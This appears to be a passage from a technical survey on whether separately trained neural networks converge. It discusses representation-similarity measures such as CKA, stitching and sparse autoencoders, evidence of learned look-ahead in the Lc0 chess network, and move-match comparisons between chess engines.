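Suppose we run the same positions through two networks and record the activations as X and Y, with one row per position and one column per activation. The simplest comparison is a linear mapping, a matrix W that makes XW as close as possible to Y. In the example above, a mapping converts m and s into m + s and m − s without error. Convergence would mean a small error on new positions both from X to Y and from Y to X, since a mapping can discard information but can't restore it. A stricter version, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, allows only rotations and reflections, so the distances between positions have to match too.

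Comparing networks through an unrestricted mapping requires many positions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) shows that a similarity measure unaffected by any reversible linear mapping is meaningless when there are more activations than positions. One layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, so such a test would need well over 16,384 positions.

They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as an alternative. It compares the relations between positions: if one network gives two positions similar activations, does the other network do so as well? After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

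CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. As *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains, rotating the activations or scaling them all equally leaves the score unchanged, but other linear mappings can change it. The table shows four invented networks, each with two activations, on four positions.

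| Position | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−10, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| CKA with A | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

B is a rotated copy of A, so it scores 1. C contains the same information as A but stretches the first activation tenfold. For A and C, XᵀY has 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 20² + 2² = 404. The denominator is 2.83 × 200.01, which gives a score of 0.71. D also scores 0.71, but it has lost the second activation and so represents positions 3 and 4 identically. A CKA score well below 1 could therefore mean that one network lacks information the other has, or only that it scales the same information differently.

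This also happens in real networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik and colleagues (2021) inserted a linear layer into the middle of a trained image classifier. They trained only this layer, to keep the classifier accurate while lowering the CKA between the activations before and after it. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. A CKA of 0.7 would normally look like a substantial difference, since separately trained networks of one common design averaged 0.92 once joined by a similar layer.

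Model stitching avoids this problem by testing whether one network can use the other's activations. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, freeze both, and train a simple layer to connect them. If the two networks have converged, the combined network should perform about as well as the originals. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that networks with different random starting weights could be stitched with little loss, even when other measures rated them as dissimilar. The paper adds that the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and 0.8 is hard to interpret. With chess engines, stitching would give a loss in Elo, which is much easier to interpret.

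Stitching can also miss differences between networks. According to *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?* (2022), CKA can respond to any structure in the activations, whereas stitching responds only to what affects the second network's performance. If AlphaZero had a concept that Lc0 lacked, Lc0's later layers might not use it, and the stitched network would still play well.

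### What researchers have measured in board games

No published study appears to have directly compared the activations of two independently trained superhuman engines, such as AlphaZero and Lc0 or networks from separate KataGo runs. There seem to be no CKA scores, linear mappings or stitched networks for any such pair. The Lc0 project has released networks of many sizes and designs, so access isn't the main obstacle.

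The closest evidence comes from the second AlphaZero run, in which probes found the same concepts at similar layers and stages of training. But a probe is fitted separately to each network, so the result would look the same even if the second run stored every concept along different directions. The runs also learned to prefer different moves. McGrath and colleagues report that in the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four AlphaZero networks gave about 90% probability to the knight move Nf6, and the other two gave almost as much to the pawn move a6.

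Hex and Go provide similar evidence. Lovering and colleagues reproduced their main Hex results with networks of different designs. In Go, Tomlin and colleagues found that patterns a simple rule can detect, such as walls and cuts, were easiest to read in the early layers of both the self-play network and the human-imitation network, while terms from human comments were easiest to read in later layers. But both networks are convolutional, and convolution combines neighbouring points first, so their design could account for much of this similarity.

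Matching layers by number could also mislead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2, and finds that it uses deeper layers at higher skill settings, even though its weights stay the same. If the layers used can change within one network, a comparison of two networks should try every pair of layers.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) compared separately trained networks directly, though the networks were not strong players. They trained several types of language model to predict Othello moves, then fitted linear mappings between the final layers of six of them, using 1,000 games to pair up the activations. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of activations point in exactly the same direction. Across seven pairs of networks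 and two datasets, the similarity ranged from 69% to 93%. It ranged from 73% to 97% with a method that found the mapping without paired activations.

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the networks share an understanding of the game, but their results call for caution. The networks in this test had learned from only 20,000 games and still chose an illegal move between 15% and 38% of the time, so they had not mastered Othello. The method without pairs sometimes scored higher despite having less information, which suggests that the scores depend partly on the fitting procedure. The results also don't include a score for unrelated activations for comparison.

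Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, show how much that omission can matter. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares, then compared the directions that represented the same board features in each game. The similarity was 0.03 before rotation, no better than chance, and 0.98 after the best rotation. But fitting a rotation to random directions in the same way gave 0.68, so the fitting alone can produce a score that sounds high. That figure applies only to their set-up and can't simply be subtracted from Yuan and Søgaard's scores.

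Chawla and colleagues also ran a test similar to stitching. They fed the network an ordinary game, rotated its activations at one layer and let the remaining layers continue. The network then predicted the corresponding moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly, at every layer except the last. The rotated activations were therefore similar enough for the later layers to use. This shows that one network can hold two rotated versions of the same board, but both came from a single training run, so the test doesn't show whether separate runs would also differ only by a rotation.

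### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that separate networks become more alike as they become more capable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their hypothesis as convergence towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in the models' design, training data or type of input.

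Their main evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the k other inputs with the most similar activations in one network, did the same in a second network, and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. If four of a chess position's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the overlap is 0.4. More capable vision and language models had more overlap.

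The evidence for the hypothesis comes from other kinds of model, so for game engines it is a prediction to test. Recent work has also weakened the hypothesis. Board games look like an easy case for it, since every engine for a game learns about the same small world.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways larger networks can look more alike by chance. The number of activations in a layer affects the similarity score that even unrelated activations would get. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so researchers who report the best pair are more likely to find a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' activations were no longer matched by input, and used the resulting scores as the baseline.

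After this correction, similarity measured by CKA and Procrustes alignment largely stopped growing with model size, but similarity measured by nearest neighbours still grew. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks come to agree about which inputs are close to each other but not about the distances. It presents this as a refinement, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but the new claim is much weaker. For example, two chess engines could agree that a set of positions are all similar but disagree about how that set relates to other positions.

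Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how one measures it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes results from Koepke and colleagues (2026), who found that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply when the test includes more inputs but k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. The overlap is stable if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs. One would expect this if the models share broad groupings but not fine distinctions. With a million inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are all very close, and the models no longer agree on which they are.

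*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. It accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but argues that this doesn't establish a single underlying reality. The objection matters less for board games, where known rules produce the positions. But agreement on the rules is not very interesting, because two engines could represent the pieces and legal moves in the same way and still evaluate positions differently.

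The nearest-neighbour test would have a related problem in chess. Successive positions from one game differ by a single move, so almost any network would treat them as neighbours, and so would a program that just compared the boards square by square. A fair test would use one position per game and check how much of the overlap could be explained by similarity between the raw boards.

Network architecture can also affect CKA scores. *Universality and individuality* compared small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, on three simple tasks. Even among networks that had learned the same task, the scores clustered by architecture. A low CKA score between Stockfish's small network and an Lc0 transformer might likewise reflect their architectures more than any difference in what they learned about chess.

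### Matching features

CKA gives one number for a whole layer and doesn't identify what two networks have in common. A sparse autoencoder can give a more detailed answer by splitting activations into separate features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which uses the method on chess and Othello networks, writes it as

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here x is the list of activations for one input, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum close to x while keeping most features at zero for each input. A researcher looks at the positions that activate a feature most and tries to describe what they have in common. A transcoder works similarly but predicts the output of part of a network from that part's input. Two features in different networks match if they are active on the same positions,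 and convergence would mean that most features in each network have a match in the other.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) includes a small test of this kind on a 10-layer chess network saved at four levels of strength. It correlated features between the saved versions and found signs that earlier layers had more features in common. The versions were stages of the same network's training, so the comparison provides little evidence about independently trained engines. The paper leaves training one autoencoder on several networks at once for future work.

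*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing the ideal pair of networks, because it uses the same transformer design for both. Leela-CF was trained on Lc0's self-play games, and the Lc0 engine is over 100 Elo stronger with it than with a convolutional network of similar size. Maia-3 was trained on human games from Lichess and correctly predicts the player's move 57.1% of the time. Both networks represent each square of the board separately, so a researcher can trace a feature to particular squares and compare the networks square by square.

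A transcoder trained on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3 produced 8,192 features. Their order is arbitrary, so the first 20 from each layer serve as a rough sample. Many are familiar to chess players, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop or a king in danger of checkmate on the back rank. Of the 38 features with captions, six are marked "Not interpretable" and one is only partly interpretable. Some captions combine unrelated things, such as a rook in the corner and a possible move by a central pawn. Two features from the same layer have nearly identical captions, about squares that pawns of both colours control.

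Monroe and colleagues did not train a transcoder on Leela-CF, so nobody knows how many of these features the engine shares. They show examples of attention, the mechanism that determines which squares exchange information, in both networks, but they measured attention patterns systematically only in Maia-3. In one part of Leela-CF, the attention covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game.

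*UniMaia* (2026) freezes the weights of a Chessformer-type Lc0 network and adds a trained branch that steers it towards human-like moves. This is a further hint that engines and models of human play are compatible, because the engine's activations must be at least somewhat useful for predicting human moves. However, the added branch may account for much of the predictive accuracy.

If a second transcoder were trained on Leela-CF, the number of matching features would be hard to interpret, because even autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, using autoencoders with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in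 both. They found the same problem in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. They conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a full list of what the model uses.

The overlap also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as the number of features. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in a post an overlap of about 53% in another test, and found that the overlap fell as the number of features grew. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so a clear caption doesn't show that a feature is one of the network's basic units. The near-duplicates in Maia-3 are consistent with this.

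Any study that compares Go engines by the features their autoencoders share needs to train several autoencoders on each engine, with the same number of features, and use the overlap within one engine as the ceiling. If autoencoders for two different engines shared 25% of their features, and two autoencoders for the same engine shared only 30%, the engines would be almost as similar as the method could detect. Without the second figure, the 25% overlap could be mistaken for strong evidence that the engines represent positions differently.

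Rotation can also hide a match. In *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), an independent researcher took nine small language models that differed in their random starting weights and applied the first one's autoencoder to the others. In nearly all the internal layers, this reconstructed the activations worse than using their average. After the best rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variation. The researcher infers that the models have the same features in rotated form, but random noise with the same average and spread scored 94% to 98%. A good score after rotation may therefore show little more than a similar spread of activations.

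A crosscoder learns one set of features jointly from both networks, so researchers do not have to match two separate lists. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on pairs of language models with different designs, using 100 million pairs of activations, and then changed some of the features to check that they affected the models' behaviour. Chess would be simpler in one respect, because two engines can receive exactly the same position, whereas language models can split the same text into different tokens. Researchers would still need to repeat the training with different random starts, because a crosscoder's features could be as unstable as those Paulo and Belrose studied.

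## Do neural networks learn to look ahead as search programs do?

Programmers wrote alpha-beta search and MCTS to examine future moves, but a neural network contains no such instructions. It turns a position into move probabilities in a single forward pass (one run through its layers), and it could do this purely by recognising patterns on the current board. If it instead works out future moves internally, two very different designs have converged on the same method. That would be a deeper similarity than shared concepts, because it concerns how an engine reaches a decision.

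Lc0's training encourages look-ahead to some extent, because the policy output would match its training targets better if the network could predict the results of MCTS. But training rewards only the results, so the network can produce them by any method that fits into its layers.

### Patching one combination

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, provided the first strong evidence of look-ahead. They studied a 15-layer Lc0 transformer, using only its policy output, without MCTS. In one of their examples, White can force mate in two. The knight moves to g6 with check, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and the rook mates by moving from d4 to h4. A network that looks ahead should hold information about the rook's arrival on h4, although h4 is empty at the start.

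This network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations to see what changes:

1. Run the original position through the network and note the probability p of the knight sacrifice.
2. Run a "corrupted" position, which differs only on h6, and save its activations. The rook will give mate along the file that contains h6, and the change makes the network reject the sacrifice.
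3. Run the original position again, but at one square in one layer, swap in the saved activations. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the sacrifice, log(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

A large fall means the network was using information stored at that square and layer, which a probe cannot show. In the example, patching an early layer had the largest effect at h6, the only square where the inputs differed. In the middle layers the largest effect was at h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers it was at g6, where the knight lands.

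The result depends on choosing a good corruption. If the original and corrupted positions differed in an obvious way, many squares would matter and the test would show little. The researchers therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They chose one that made Lc0 abandon the correct move but hardly affected a far weaker network with 390,000 parameters.

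### Results across thousands of puzzles

The weak network also helped select the positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, or if Lc0 gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

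The example was typical. When the researchers patched layer 10 at the square where the player's next move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares not directly involved, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They then investigated how this information reaches the decision. Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, each with a 64 × 64 table of weights that determines how much each square draws on every other. One head, L12H12, often passed information from the landing square of the player's second move to the landing square of the first. Setting the single weight that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

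Other heads had weights that followed the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the player's second move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square. This would prevent the network from working out what the rook could do there. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

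Finally, the team fitted a probe to predict where the player's second move would land. It gave every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_a)

Here h_y is the list of activations at y, h_a is the list at the first move's landing square, and U and V are fitted matrices. The probe picked the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy of the network. The 92% is high partly because the puzzles were selected for forced lines that Lc0 already plays correctly, but the gap shows that training put the information in the activations.

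Together these results are good evidence that the network uses information about a particular future move to choose its current one. They apply to difficult tactical positions, mostly sacrifices, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also tested only one line of play per position, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines.

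### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines in the same network. Probes could detect the destination squares of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves, though accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh. L12H12 also seemed to carry information from these later moves, so the network may reuse one mechanism at several distances.

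However, the mechanism is selective. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, especially if the line ended in mate. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. A general method of calculation shouldn't depend so much on whether the opponent recaptures.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network evaluates both lines and that each first move depends on its own continuation. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines, because the probabilities must add up to one, so making one move less likely makes the other more likely.

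*Tracing the Thought*, the April 2026 study of BT4, a newer Lc0 transformer, offers similar evidence. The researchers approximated each layer with 16,384 features, of which 30 were active on each square. They removed features one at a time to see which affected a move's probability and which affected later features. The resulting network of influences is the move's "pathway". Their approximation captured at least 60% of the variation in each layer's output, so the pathways leave out some of the computation.

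One pathway was for a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, the same combination Jenner and colleagues used. Features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and later features carried that information to g6. BT4 therefore seems to handle the combination much as the older network does. Both networks come from the same project and learned from the results of the same kind of search, so this is a replication within one family of engines rather than independent convergence.

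The study also compared the pathways of the network's top two moves in each position. It took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number shared by both sets by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 7% and fell to 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes this as parallel reasoning about different moves. The network's design would encourage such separation anyway, because the output layer calculates a move's score from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

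### When the network finds a move and then rejects it

A network that can look ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 paper since revised, shows this in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. It uses the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the output layer to an earlier layer's activations. This gives a probability for every move after each layer, so the layers could play against each other.

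| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the normal output) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until layer 11, and then more than doubles. The late rise begins at about the depth where L12H12 operates, which is consistent with look-ahead contributing to it, although these layers also perform many other computations.

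In other puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move highest, but the network's final output was a different move. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and nearly half ended in checkmate. In 68%, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

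An intermediate layer might have produced these moves by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests. The results resembled those for solved puzzles. The landing square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move, and a probe identified that second move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In some puzzles, patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one important weight in L12H12 removed it from first place in 30% of these. Look-ahead therefore contributed to solutions that the network later discarded.

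The paper blames a learned preference for safe play. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change a human concept c, such as king safety:

Δc(layer) = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. The values of c came from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

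The researchers then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats influenced the network less. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is strong evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the problem, but it doesn't prove that the intervention simply uncovers solutions the network had already calculated. Aggressive moves are often the right answer in puzzles, so making a network more aggressive should help even where look-ahead isn't involved. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Random changes of the same size helped much less, so the direction of the change clearly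 matters, though some of the benefit probably comes from a general preference for aggressive moves.

The preference for safety is usually useful. When the researchers read the policy one layer early, it chose the correct first move in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles but lost it in 23.3% of the puzzles that the full network solves. The training objective favored the correct moves, since Lc0's training search put 93% of its visits on them on average when run on the forgotten puzzles. Such positions are probably too rare in self-play for the network to learn them as exceptions to its preference for safety.

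### The case for pattern matching

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the main sceptical case. It argues that the network has learned multi-move patterns. A pattern for the g6 sacrifice, for example, would have to include the rook's access to h4, so h4 would matter in a patching test even if the network never calculated moves ahead. Unfamiliar positions would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general search algorithm should still work there but a collection of patterns should not.

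To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which look different from positions in normal games. After filtering, 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move remained. The Lc0 network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But it solved longer mates more often than short ones, although longer mates should be harder to calculate. Its value output also put White's winning chances at an average of only about 40% for mates where it chose the right move and about 30% for those it missed, whereas a player who had seen a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning.

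A co-author of the look-ahead paper replied that these problems may be so hard that the network often guesses the first move without seeing why it works. The original study excluded most easy guesses by using only puzzles that the weak network failed to solve. Its published version also answers part of the objection about the value output. When Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions for that output, the estimated chance of winning fell in much the same way as the probability of the correct move. Information about future moves therefore reaches the value output, at least in positions from ordinary games.

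The result about length is also hard to interpret. As p.b. noted, composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to be clever, so they may choose especially surprising first moves. BT4 shows the opposite trend on Lichess puzzles. Without search, it solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. Calculation would produce this decline, but so would pattern matching if longer patterns are rarer in training.

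The strongest evidence against a simple store of patterns is that the same components work across thousands of positions, with different pieces on different squares. L12H12 would be surprising if the network had memorised each combination separately. But because it depends on recaptures and mates, it looks more like a flexible template for certain tactics than a general method. Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In the discussion of p.b.'s post, the look-ahead author also expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns, not a crisp algorithm.

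Testing the network on unfamiliar rules would be more informative than further patching. p.b. suggested briefly training it on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one king. A real look-ahead algorithm should adapt quickly, because only the goal has changed. However, both sides in the dispute expected the result to be hard to interpret.

### How much this resembles search

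The network most clearly resembles search programs in how far it looks ahead, but the resemblance is limited. The evidence is solid that it uses the player's next move after the current one, and weaker for moves up to seven ahead. A forward pass always has the same number of layers, so the network can't calculate further in positions that require it, whereas alpha-beta search and MCTS can go deeper with more time.

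The resemblance in breadth is weaker. The network can develop at least two candidate moves side by side, but no study has found anything like a tree in which it tries several replies to each. Alpha-beta search relies on examining the opponent's replies. Probes could read the square of the opponent's reply from the network, but patching that square had little effect when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves. This may be partly because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with obvious replies. BT4 does take defenders into account. In one position where the queen could give mate on h7, researchers altered a feature to make a rook appear to defend that square, and the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

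That position also shows how unreliable a forward pass can be. Even before the intervention, BT4 gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8%, higher than that of an immediate checkmate. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which was irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. A search program that examines the mating queen move can't make this mistake, because it applies the rules of chess, under which checkmate ends the game.

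Even a small search corrects most of the network's errors. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gave the full Lc0 engine the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions it could examine:

| Positions examined | Forgotten puzzles where it played the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 (the policy's choice) | 0.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

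The network's internal look-ahead is therefore a partial substitute for search. It is good enough to find many combinations, but it is much shallower, narrower and less reliable. It is also only modest evidence that different designs converge, because the network learned from the results of MCTS. DeepMind's searchless transformer would be a better test, since its training data came from Stockfish's alpha-beta search. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may have learned look-ahead too, but no published study appears to have repeated their experiments on it.

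## Do different engines choose the same moves?

The simplest way to compare two engines is to give them the same positions and count how often they choose the same move. Engine programmers and hobbyists have done most of this work, so the results are mainly in forum posts and on personal websites. The move-match rate is hard to interpret because even two perfect players would sometimes choose different moves.

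### How often would perfect players agree?

Chess and Go have no hidden information and no element of chance, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. Strictly, a best move is any move that preserves that result. A drawn chess position might have ten such moves, and a perfect player would have no reason under the rules to prefer one of them.

Suppose that position i has kᵢ best moves and that two perfect players each pick one of them at random. They match with probability 1/kᵢ, so over N positions their expected match rate is

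match rate = (1/N) Σ 1/kᵢ

Kai Laskos, a long-standing member of the chess-programming forum TalkChess, calculated in *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?* (2019) that two perfect players would agree on 60 + 40/2 = 80% of moves if 60% of positions have one best move and 40% have two. A weaker player who finds the only good move in 70% of the first group and one of the two good moves in 80% of the second would match a perfect player on 0.7 × 60 + 0.8 × 40/2 = 58% of moves. Agreement with a perfect player therefore rises with strength but stops well short of 100%.

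Another member, Uri Blass, objected that most positions in real games probably have more than two best moves. If the 40% in the example had five best moves each, the perfect players would agree only 68% of the time. Endgame tablebases list the exact result of every position they cover, but they cover only positions with a few pieces, so nobody can count the best moves in a typical middlegame.

Real engines also rank equally good moves by their evaluations rather than choosing among them at random. Two perfect players with the same ranking would always agree, even if every position had ten best moves. Engines with a high match rate may therefore have found the same objectively best moves, or they may just rank equally good moves the same way.

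### What counts as a high match rate

Don Dailey, one of the programmers of the chess engine Komodo, developed the standard similarity test between 2010 and 2012. It records the move each engine chooses in 8,238 positions, and testers have used it mainly to look for engines copied from other engines.

In 2019 the chess-programming site rebel13.nl compared 135 engines in this way. Each engine looked only one move ahead, so its choices mostly reflected evaluation instead of search. Engines thought to be independent usually matched on 35% to 40% of positions. Versions of Stockfish released about a year apart matched on 74%, versions five years apart on 50%, and versions nine years apart on 39%, no more than unrelated engines. Testers commonly treated 60% as a warning sign of copying, though the site calls that threshold "really quite arbitrary".

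The choice of positions matters less than one might expect. Nobody knew exactly how Dailey had chosen his positions, so Whittington and Schröder's *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum* repeated the comparison with about 160,000 positions. The site also reports that 100,000 random positions gave the same pattern, with slightly higher match rates.

A high match rate is harder to explain. Between versions 4 and 5, the engine Houdini gained 180 Elo and its match rate with Stockfish 7 rose from 40% to 62%. The site treats such jumps as signs that programmers borrowed from a stronger engine's evaluation. But an engine that improved independently might also choose more of the same moves. A low rate doesn't prove independence either. A contributor to the forum thread *SIMEX 2.1* argued that anyone able to improve another person's engine could also make it as dissimilar to the original as they liked.

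### Networks from separate Lc0 runs

The most informative tests are Laskos's from May 2019, which used networks from several Lc0 training runs. He used Dailey's positions, which are mostly quiet ones without an obvious tactical solution, and gave each engine 100 milliseconds per position.

| Pair | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Late networks from three separate Lc0 runs | 71–75% |
| Two late networks from the same run | 82% |
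| An early and a late network from the same run | 48% |
| Early networks from two separate runs | 52% |
| Late Lc0 networks and Stockfish 10 | 49–50% |
| Stockfish 10 and a later development version | 63% |

With this many positions, chance could shift the match rates by only about one percentage point either way. Late networks from different runs chose the same move far more often than an early and a late network from the same run, although Laskos had expected separate runs to drift apart. The runs began about as different as unrelated engines and became more alike as they trained. A smaller network from a fourth run, with half as many blocks of layers, also matched the late networks on 70% to 72% of moves in a slightly longer test.

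All the networks ran in the same version of the Lc0 program with the same search, which Laskos acknowledged might contribute to the agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the early networks also ran in that program and matched the late ones much less often. The networks must have learned something in common during training.

Another possible problem is that Lc0 can hardly search in 100 milliseconds, so it mostly plays the move its policy output prefers. Laskos therefore tripled the time, which allowed 2,000 to 2,500 visits per position, more than Lc0 used in its training games. Match rates between the late networks rose by another one or two points. But a longer search may still not fully correct a preference the networks share. Christopher Whittington pointed out in the same thread that MCTS is slow to change its choice. If one move has 10,000 visits and another has 100,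 the second needs thousands more to overtake the first, even after the search finds that the second is better.

The positions were also less balanced than they were reputed to be. Ferdy (2019), another member of the forum, had Stockfish analyse each one for a second. In 40% of them, the best move scored at least a quarter of a pawn higher than the second-best, and in 20% the gap was at least half a pawn. Any strong engine might find many of these moves, which raises every match rate in the table.

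A rough correction for clear moves widens the gap between the pairs. If every engine had found all of those moves, the late Lc0 networks would have agreed on 52% to 58% of the remaining positions, and Lc0 and Stockfish on only 17%. The true figures are probably less extreme, since engines miss some clear moves when they have so little time. But easy positions can't explain why the Lc0 networks agreed with each other so much more than with Stockfish.

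Whether a position has a clear best move also depends on the engine. Laskos recalled an earlier test with opening positions that Stockfish 10 had scored within 0.05 pawns of equality. Lc0's scores for the same positions had a standard deviation of about 0.4 pawns, so it rated many of them as clearly better for one side.

### Giving Stockfish more time

If the Lc0 networks agree because they are all close to best play, a different kind of engine should agree with them more often as it gets stronger. Laskos tested this by giving Stockfish more time. In 2019, Stockfish still used a handcrafted evaluation and had not learned from Lc0's data.

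| Stockfish's time per position | Lc0's time per position | Match rate with late Lc0 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds, one processor core | 0.3 seconds | about 50% |
| 0.5 seconds, four cores | 0.3 seconds | 53–54% |
| 3 seconds, four cores | 0.3 seconds | 55–56% |
| 30 seconds, four cores | 1 second | 58–60% |

The last row comes from a second set of tests, which Laskos posted in *What the heck happens here?* in August 2019. With 30 seconds per position, Stockfish chose the same move as its own fast version only 54% of the time, less often than it matched Lc0. When Laskos grouped the engines by similarity, the slow Stockfish was grouped with the Lc0 networks instead of the other alpha-beta engines.

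This is good evidence that strength brings different engines closer together, but the grouping exaggerates the effect. The other alpha-beta engines did not get the same extra time, so a deep search was being compared with shallow ones. Alpha-beta engines also choose the same moves more often when they all search for longer. According to rebel13.nl, Ethereal 11.25 agreed with three other engines slightly more than 60% of the time at 2.5 seconds per move. In Laskos's test at 100 milliseconds, none of its match rates was much above 52%.

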